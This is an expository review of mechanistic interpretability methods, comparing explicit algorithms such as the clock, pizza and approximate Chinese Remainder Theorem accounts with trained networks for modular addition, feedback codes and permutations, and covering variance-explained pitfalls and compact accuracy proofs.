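If a formula performs as well as the part it replaces, it is sufficient for the task under the tested conditions, but the network may still compute something else. For example, Zhou and colleagues found eight versions of their short formulas for Deepcode, related by symmetry, with comparable error rates. Two of these versions differ in the sign of every c₂, and one decoder adds where the other subtracts. They send opposite signals, so at most one can describe a given network.

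If an explicit algorithm outperforms a network, that isn't evidence that the network works the same way. For example, *Nonlinear Posterior-Mean Feedback Codes for AWGN Channels* (2026) presents an explicit scheme in which the transmitter repeatedly sends the error in the receiver's current estimate. With noiseless feedback, this scheme can outperform Lightcode, a small learned feedback code.

Conversely, an algorithm with a lower score can be better evidence about the network. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network that detects four consecutive ones in a string. The paper's replacement algorithm looks for patterns of active neurons that the researchers read off the network instead of obtaining them by separate training on the task. The algorithm was just over 92% accurate, noticeably less than the network.

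Inspecting a network's signals without a replacement test is even less reliable. *Deep Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (2026) reports that a learned encoder's first transmission depends mainly on the message and its later ones mainly on the noise. The paper interprets this as a rediscovery of the principle behind the Schalkwijk–Kailath scheme. Deepcode has the same broad pattern because its designers imposed it, but its parity symbols are not linear in the noise, whereas the Schalkwijk–Kailath scheme's are. Replacing the learned encoder with the scheme's linear formula would be a more demanding test.

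Further measurements can narrow the gap between doing the task and describing the network.

To check whether a formula matches a learned encoder on each input, a researcher can give both the same messages, and the same noise if there is feedback, and compare the signals they send. Solution 3 fails this test for block 3 despite its low error rate.

Agreement between decoders is weaker evidence. Devroye and colleagues proved that, for a fixed encoder, only the decoder that outputs the true probability of each bit minimises the usual training loss. Two well-trained decoders for the same code should therefore give similar outputs, whatever steps they use. For example, the neural turbo decoder in *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018) was built from layers that first learned to imitate BCJR, while the one in *DeepTurbo* (2019) was trained without any knowledge of BCJR, and both were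 highly reliable.

**Agreement on errors.** When Clausius and colleagues froze their encoder, six rounds of BCJR did slightly worse than the neural decoder, and 32 rounds did better at low signal-to-noise ratios. At 4.5 dB, 71.5% of BCJR's faulty blocks had a single wrong bit, compared with 66.0% of the neural decoder's. This suggests the two decoders make somewhat different errors.

To find out whether the neural decoder and the explicit algorithm fail on the same blocks, the researcher has to give both the same received signals and count their shared errors. Some signals are so noisy that any decoder will fail, so the count needs a baseline, such as the number of errors that the neural decoder shares with an optimal decoder. Zhou and colleagues collected the bits that only their formulas got wrong. The researcher should also collect the bits that only the network gets wrong, which are equally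 informative.

Training pushes decoders towards the same outputs only on the kind of noise they are trained for. Other kinds of noise are therefore more likely to reveal a difference, as the heavy-tailed channel did for TurboAE and BCJR. The researcher should freeze both decoders before changing the noise, because adapting them to it would make their outputs more similar again.

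## Telling apart algorithms that share the same linear structure

Heavy-tailed noise distinguished TurboAE's decoder from BCJR because the two treat extreme values differently. Some rival explanations are harder to tell apart because they involve the same linear structure inside the network, so finding that structure supports them all equally. The best-studied example is addition modulo p, in which sums wrap round on reaching p, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The task is small enough to check on every pair of inputs, of which there are only 3,481 modulo 59.

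### Adding angles on a circle

A network for this task first turns each number into an embedding, a learned list of activations. After training, the embeddings often contain several circles. On any one of them, the number a sits at the point

A = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p.

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. A linear probe can read both coordinates, so the circle is linear structure over the real numbers. Some language models also place numbers on circles.

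Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. Its embeddings had substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They proposed that the network adds numbers by adding angles. Later researchers named this the clock algorithm:

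1. Place a and b at the points A and B on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point whose angle is the sum: cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Score each possible answer c by the inner product of this point with C = (cos wc, sin wc). The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

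One frequency would be enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the margin would be tiny. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

The weights fit this account well. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the outputs.

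### Keeping and removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network needs these frequencies, starting from a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷:

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove one key frequency from the outputs | Significantly higher |
| Remove one other frequency from the outputs | No harm |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the outputs | 70% lower |
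| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 50% lower |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | Rises to 5.27 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the MLP activations | 77% lower |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network without its ten directions does worse than that. The components outside the key frequencies slightly hurt performance.

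Applying the same two ablations during training showed when the structure formed. The network memorised its training pairs in about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing the key frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, and keeping only those frequencies worked increasingly well, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, a delayed improvement called grokking.

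In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) added a control using random frequencies. Their networks, trained modulo 31, have 15 possible frequencies. When they kept only the six strongest input frequencies in their standard network, accuracy was 86%, compared with 40% when they kept six random ones. When they removed the six strongest, accuracy was 19%, compared with 62% when they removed six random ones.

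These ablations are good evidence that the networks depend on a few frequencies. They don't show how a network combines the two numbers at each frequency, which it could do without multiplying.

### Averaging the points instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm, which begins with the same circles but averages the two points. By the standard formulas for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

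(A + B)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, though possibly on opposite sides of the centre. The points closest to one of these lines form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm.

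To get from the line to the sum, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The exact value of cos 2t is this difference multiplied by |cos t| + |sin t|, which is always between 1 and 1.42. With t = w(a + b)/2, the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates differ by approximately

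|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)).

The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so the network never has to multiply two inputs. The inner product with C then gives the score. The two algorithms' output formulas for one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

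The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, modulo 12 with k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so 1 and 7 are opposite each other at 30 and 210 degrees, and 2 and 8 are opposite each other at 60 and 240 degrees. Both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, so no calculation that starts from the midpoint can tell them apart, even though 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. The clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 240 degrees, the position of 8, for the first pair and 300 degrees, the position of 10, for the second.

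For four pairs whose sum is 8, the right answer gets these scores:

| | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as small as 0.027 when p is 59. Circles at other frequencies help, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

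Zhong and colleagues also found circles at double the frequency of the main ones. On such a circle, numbers that are opposite on the main circle are next to each other, and the midpoint already points along the angle w(a + b), up to sign. These extra circles could make up for the pizza algorithm's weakness, but they contributed little in the finished network. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra circles alone gave 16.7%.

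The 77% fall in loss from keeping only the waves in a + b is not evidence for multiplication, because the same ablation could also improve a pizza network. It would replace the extra factor in the pizza formula with its average, 2/π, which leaves the clock formula on a smaller scale, without the weak scores for nearly opposite numbers. The share of variance that waves in a + b explained is more useful evidence, because it was 93% to 98% and would be only 81% in a pure pizza network.

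### Three tests on two networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 59. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always had equal weight. Model B had ordinary attention, which can weight the numbers differently for each input and so lets the network multiply. Both networks solved the task and had almost perfectly circular embeddings.

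| | Model A | Model B | Pure pizza | Pure clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 on one circle | Undefined |

The last two columns follow from the formulas.

#### Gradient symmetry

This test measures how the score of an answer c changes when either A or B moves slightly. If the network uses only the midpoint, the same small shift has the same effect whether it is applied to A or B, and moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions has no effect. In the clock formula, the score rises fastest when A moves at the angle w(c − b) and B at the angle w(c − a). The cosine similarity of these two directions is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs (a, b).

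Model A's score rules out the multiplication of separate inputs, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the pizza algorithm, because giving both numbers equal weight makes the gradients nearly equal whatever the later layers do. Model B clearly differs from Model A, but its 33% is too far from zero for a pure clock, even allowing for sampling error from the 100 combinations of a, b and c that Zhong and colleagues used.

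#### Distance irrelevance

This test uses only the logits of the correct answers. The researcher finds their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low result means the logit depends mainly on a − b, as expected from the pizza algorithm's extra factor. By this measure, the difference explains at most 97% of the logit variance in Model A and 28% in Model B.

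High distance irrelevance is harder to interpret. The pure clock formula gives every right answer the same score, so there is no variation to divide up, and a real network's result depends entirely on how it departs from the formula. Replacing the logits with random numbers would give a result of about 0.99. A high value is therefore evidence against the pizza algorithm, but not evidence for the clock. Zhong and colleagues use the two tests in a similar way, treating low distance irrelevance as the sign of a pizza and using high gradient symmetry to rule out a clock.

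#### One circle at a time

The researchers also kept only one circle in Model A's embeddings and compared all the resulting outputs with each formula:

| Circle's frequency | Variance explained by the clock formula | Variance explained by the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

Someone who knew only the clock algorithm could have mistaken 75% for a good fit to a noisy network, especially after finding the circles that the algorithm predicts. The figure is high because the clock and pizza formulas overlap. The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the clock formula explains (2/π)²/(1/2) = 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in perfect pizza outputs.

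Isolating a circle also made the errors easier to predict. With a single circle, Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its overall accuracy rose to 91.4%, while Model B reached 100%.

If p is prime and a network used every frequency equally, the factors |cos(w(a − b)/2)| would have the same sum for every pair of different numbers a and b. The test of distance irrelevance could then miss a network that runs the pizza algorithm on every circle.

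### Variance explained can rank the explanations wrongly

Sager and colleagues needed to know whether networks trained by different methods had learned the same algorithm. They built artificial outputs from each formula and found an 81% overlap in both directions. They concluded that they could not tell the algorithms apart by explained variance alone.

The clock's terms explained only 57% of the variance in Sager and colleagues' standard network, compared with 75% in Zhong and colleagues' Model A, which follows the pizza formula almost exactly. The comparison is uneven, because Sager and colleagues fitted the complete outputs and Zhong and colleagues isolated circles, but it shows that there is no safe threshold for a good fit.

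The improvement from adding pizza terms to the clock terms was more informative. It raised the explained variance by 0.19 in artificial pizza outputs, but by at most 0.0012 in the trained networks, about as much as in noise. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Both results are evidence against the pizza algorithm, although random numbers would also give a distance irrelevance of about 0.98 modulo 31.

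The clock terms leave 43% of the variance in the standard network unexplained, but the fitted clock function alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The unexplained parts had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks with different starting weights, which is little evidence of a second shared algorithm.

### Networks between and beyond the two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixes of fixed and ordinary attention to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to look like clocks, and those with less tended to look like pizzas. Wider networks required more ordinary attention to look like clocks. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

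Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. A researcher who examined only the circular networks could overestimate how often training produces either algorithm.

### The case for one shared algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out, in different ways, the same algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

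The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets.

A wave can represent such a set. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so its value depends only on a number's remainder after division by six. Modulo 67, the same wave almost repeats every six numbers, and a neuron that responds to its peaks selects what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the possible answers differently, and a few frequencies together identify the correct one.

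In their model, a first-layer neuron of frequency k receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are its phases, the shifts that set where each wave peaks. There are three main pieces of evidence for the account:

- The researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, usually without lowering their accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b.
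- The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the growth was similar in clock and pizza networks. A theorem in the paper explains why so few are enough. Modulo 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by a tenth of the highest possible score.
- Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as one would expect if they were using something like the ordinary theorem.

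The frequency counts are better evidence than the approximate cosets because they could have differed from the prediction. An approximate coset can be a stretch of the circle of any length, and McCracken and colleagues note that every wave-like neuron fits their theorem. Once the neurons are known to be wave-like, finding that they select approximate cosets adds almost nothing. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are an exception to the account, because they learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the account extends to other groups, including permutations, where researchers also disagree about the learned algorithm.

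### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025 the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) compared the geometry of the networks in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the values these neurons receive before the ReLU. If φ = φ′ for every neuron, the values depend only on A + B and lie on a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the values depend on A and B separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If attention had already computed the clock's point at the angle w(a + b), the values would form a circle.

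The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in a set of neurons, and the points formed almost identical discs. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a was close to b, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza.

To check whether this held beyond two networks, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. The distributions of these pairs were only 0.03 apart for transformers with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from the distribution for networks that receive A and B side by side. In a separate analysis of holes in the data, in networks of up to three layers, the researchers mostly found discs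 in the first layer of both kinds of transformer and tori in the side-by-side networks.

The paper's theorem excludes the clock's circle from the first layer, but it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which rules out multiplication from the start. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well this assumption fits real networks.

The fit is good but not perfect. With ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also receive a wave in a + b, so the attention does multiply to some extent. Zhong and colleagues' tests also separate the two groups on average, though individual networks overlap. The distance between fixed and ordinary attention was 0.775 on gradient symmetry, listed in the paper's table as a very strong difference, and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that both architectures implement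 the same algorithm, unless the algorithm is described broadly enough to ignore the difference.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both architectures contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in a + b in later layers and the outputs.

### How a disc can produce the angle of the sum

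In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how a network that adds its embeddings can get a wave in a + b from a disc. They trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Almost every neuron used a single frequency, and a neuron with input phase φ had output weights close to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase was double its input phase.

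The doubling makes sense because the neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The ReLU turns this into a mixture of waves, including cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), whose amplitude is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The output weights match that wave. Within each frequency, the phases are evenly spaced around the circle, so the other terms cancel when the network sums over its neurons, leaving a result proportional to the pizza formula. Yip and co-authors had described this kind of sum over phases as numerical integration in 2024.

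He and colleagues prove that the complete network approximates a "flawed indicator function" of the right answer. The flaw is easiest to see if the neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The extra factor then becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and with all frequencies weighted equally, the scores peak at a + b, with false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer is 11 and the false peaks are at 6 and 16. A network that multiplied the coordinates exactly would have no false peaks, so researchers could also look for them when comparing algorithms.

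### When two procedures count as the same

The two sides disagree about how much multiplication the attention mechanism does before the first layer of neurons, and further measurements can settle that factual question. But most of the dispute is about how much detail a description must include for two procedures to count as the same.

| What the description includes | Fixed and ordinary attention |
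|---|---|
| The answers | The same |
| A few frequencies that together single out the answer | The same |
| The shape formed by the first-layer neurons' inputs | Nearly the same |
| The output formula for one circle | Can differ by a factor that depends on a − b |
| The response to moving A and B in opposite directions | Almost none with fixed attention, some with ordinary attention |

McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas they say earlier researchers used it for what a group of neurons does at one frequency. They compare their usage to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores the places it has yet to visit in a queue or a linked list.

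It is reasonable to compare the clock and pizza formulas to a queue and a linked list, but a queue and a linked list give identical results, while the two formulas give different scores and fail on different inputs when there are few circles. An engineer needs the more detailed description to predict errors, but the broader one is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition depends on a chosen level of detail, because without one it gives absurd results. To apply it, the researchers alter the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the altered versions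 resemble their own original more than the other network.

They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. So two algorithms can be partly alike, and it may be better to describe how similar the clock and pizza algorithms are than to give a yes or no answer.

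Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also describes the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies them. Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza as a distinct alternative and find no sign of it. Their result doesn't contradict the finding of discs, because their networks receive the two numbers side by side, and such networks form a torus.

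### A procedure for separating rivals

1. List the algorithms that predict the structure. For circles, these include the clock, the pizza and a mixture of the two. The list should not assume that the network must use waves. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, the fact that Fourier features can represent modular addition does not mean that training has to find them.
2. Derive where their predictions differ most. On Model A's circle of frequency 17, numbers that differ by 26 or 33 are almost opposite each other. For these pairs, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1, and the pizza formula gives it 0.027. Pairs of equal numbers are useless for this purpose, because both formulas give a score of 1.
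3. Measure there, one circle at a time. Instead of choosing between two fixed formulas, a researcher can estimate the strength of cos(w(a + b − c)) separately for each value of a − b. A clock gives a flat curve, a pizza gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and a mixture gives something in between.
4. Run the same measurement on artificial outputs from each rival and on noise. Without this step, nobody would know that the wrong formula can explain 81% of the variance.
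5. Test the steps as well as the outputs. Moving A and B by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves their midpoint unchanged, so it should not affect a pizza network, but it should usually change a clock network's scores. If the architecture already guarantees one of these results, the test says little about what training found.

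## Measuring what an approximate explanation leaves out

The clock formula explained 75% of the variance in a network that follows the pizza formula. Even a much closer fit can mislead, because the residual, the part of the output that a formula does not reproduce, may be small on average but still determine the network's answer on particular inputs.

### A 98% fit with wrong answers

Suppose a network takes the majority vote of three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1. It computes 10x₁ + 9x₂ + 2x₃ and outputs the sign. The sign always matches the majority because any two of the weights add up to more than the third.

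A researcher proposes the formula 10x₁ + 9x₂. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the variance of the output is 10² + 9² + 2² = 185, and the formula accounts for 181 of that, or 97.8%. But the formula always has the same sign as x₁, so it gives the wrong answer on the two inputs where the other two variables both have the opposite sign from x₁. The table lists the four inputs with x₁ = +1. The other four are the same inputs with every sign flipped.

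| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Network's output | Formula | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 17 | 19 | −2 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The residual, 2x₃, contains 2.2% of the variance, but its sign matches the majority on six of the eight inputs, as often as the formula's sign does.

A large residual can also be harmless, as the 43% of the variance outside the clock terms was in Sager and colleagues' standard network.

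The network gives the same answer as the formula on any input where the residual is smaller than the formula's lead. A researcher who knows only that the residual never exceeds 2 in absolute value can be certain of the network's answer when the formula gives 19 or −19, but not when it gives 1 or −1. From this bound, the researcher can prove that the network is right on at least half of the inputs without running it on any of them. The network's actual accuracy is 100%, so the formula leaves half of that accuracy unexplained.

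### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof uses an explanation of a trained network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, with less calculation than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

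Each network has a single attention head and no MLP block. According to the explanation, the head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The largest number therefore contributes most to the output, though not by much if the second-largest is only one smaller.

The proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns more than a network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, and a run of that program on the network being studied. The program's result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, and a wrong explanation can make it too low but can't push it above the true value. To save calculation, the program relies on the explanation for part of the network's behaviour and assumes that everything else takes the values that would reduce accuracy the most.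 Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation".

The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

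The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It checks only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Any other sequence has four different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on such a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that use only those four numbers and have the same largest and last number.

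The last two proofs differ in how they treat a number that affects two parts of the network. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the number is small and 10 when it is large, while the other adds 10 when it is small and 0 when it is large. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a total of 0, because it combines a small number in one part with a large number in the other. Gross and colleagues knew from the explanation that some parts hardly vary with certain inputs, so they moved the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

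#### Why faithful explanations give tighter bounds

A proof has to allow for the worst behaviour of whatever the explanation leaves out, so a more faithful explanation needs a smaller allowance. The explanation here keeps only one pattern in the table of attention scores, the preference for larger numbers. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In networks where this ratio was higher, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds, which is some evidence that more faithful explanations need smaller allowances. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

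*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to grade an explanation of a network's mechanism, no matter how they found the explanation. The tightness of the proven bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

#### Why larger models are harder

Small errors can add up to a large one in the worst case. If 100 components each have an independent error of +1 or −1, the total is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that can't rely on independence has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

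They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. One alternative they suggest is to estimate the typical error instead of guaranteeing the worst case. That might work for larger models, but it would lose the protection against rare failures that makes a proof attractive.

### An MLP block that estimates an integral

Gross and colleagues' networks had no MLP blocks, whose nonlinear functions make them harder to summarise. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the MLP block of a pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59. The network has fixed attention, four main frequencies and 512 neurons in the block. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the block computes by running it on every input, but had not explained how.

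As in He and colleagues' networks, a neuron with phase φ receives the wave cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, and its output weights follow the wave cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues considered what the neurons would add up to if there were infinitely many, with phases spread evenly around the circle. The sum then becomes an integral with an exact value:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

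where φ runs from −π to π. Multiplying by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza formula. A real block has finitely many neurons, so it estimates the area under the curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights.

The weights of the main network support this account. For most neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the input weights and over 98% in the output weights. The output phase was twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99. The phases also covered the whole circle, though no more evenly than random phases would. The gaps between them had a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049, and the mean and standard deviation are also about equal for random phases.

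#### The error bound

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at any point the curve differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Yip and colleagues added up these maximum differences over all the rectangles and included an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double. The resulting single bound holds for every a, b and c. Calculating it takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the block on all 3,481 pairs.

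| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a limit of 1 would be no better than assuming that the block outputs zero. All four limits are below 1, but each is more than ten times the actual error, so part of the block's accuracy remains unexplained. Where the rectangles are too dense on one stretch of the curve and too sparse on the next, the two errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

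They also trained 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, the main frequency of every neuron's input matched that of its output weights, leaving aside neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. In 78 of the 100 networks with no mismatches, the output phases were double the input phases at every main frequency, with an R² above 0.9. Just over half of all the networks passed both checks, so it would be unsafe to assume that the account fits a new network without testing it.

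### How secondary frequencies repair the weak cases

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the pizza formula explained only 86% of the variance in the outputs, while the clock formula explained 98%. If the integral fully described the network, its outputs would follow the pizza formula. The clock formula's better fit is surprising because fixed attention cannot multiply the two inputs together, as the clock algorithm does.

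To find the source, the researchers split each ReLU into two halves, using max(0, x) = |x|/2 + x/2. According to the integral, the x/2 half should contribute nothing, and the error limits above cover only the |x|/2 half. When they kept only the |x|/2 half, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%, so the x/2 half had been making the network look like a clock.

That half is not empty because each neuron also responds weakly to a second frequency, which is almost always double the first. A neuron with a main frequency of 12, for example, has a second frequency of 24. For a main frequency of 22 it is 15, because 15 and 44 give the same cosine wave modulo 59. The phase of the second wave is about twice that of the first, plus half a turn. Over all the neurons, the second waves add a term proportional to

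−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the main term is close to zero. But cos(w(a − b)) is then close to −1, which is when the extra term most strongly supports the right answer. When a and b are equal, the extra term counts against the right answer, but the main term is large enough that the right answer still leads.

The table shows the right answer's score if the extra term is one third as strong as the main one, a ratio chosen for illustration:

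| Angle between a and b | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main term only | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both terms | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The combined score is nearly flat over most of the range, as the clock formula predicts. With this ratio, the clock formula would explain 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 89%, close to the measured 98% and 86%. A network can therefore produce clock-like output without using the clock algorithm.

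Yip and colleagues note that the network would still work without the correction, so its main effect is to widen narrow leads. About 84% of the neurons in their other networks had the same doubled frequency. Zhong and colleagues tested one circle at a time, so they could not have detected the effect, because keeping a single circle removes the circle at double its frequency.

### Matrices or cosets

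Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations, again over what the first explanation left out. A permutation of five objects is like a shuffle of five cards, and there are 120 possible shuffles. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other. The order of the two shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

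In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The sign representation uses a single number, +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The standard representation treats the five cards as the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, and each 4-by-4 matrix rotates or reflects the shape so that its corners move as the cards do.

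In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. To score each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and takes the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

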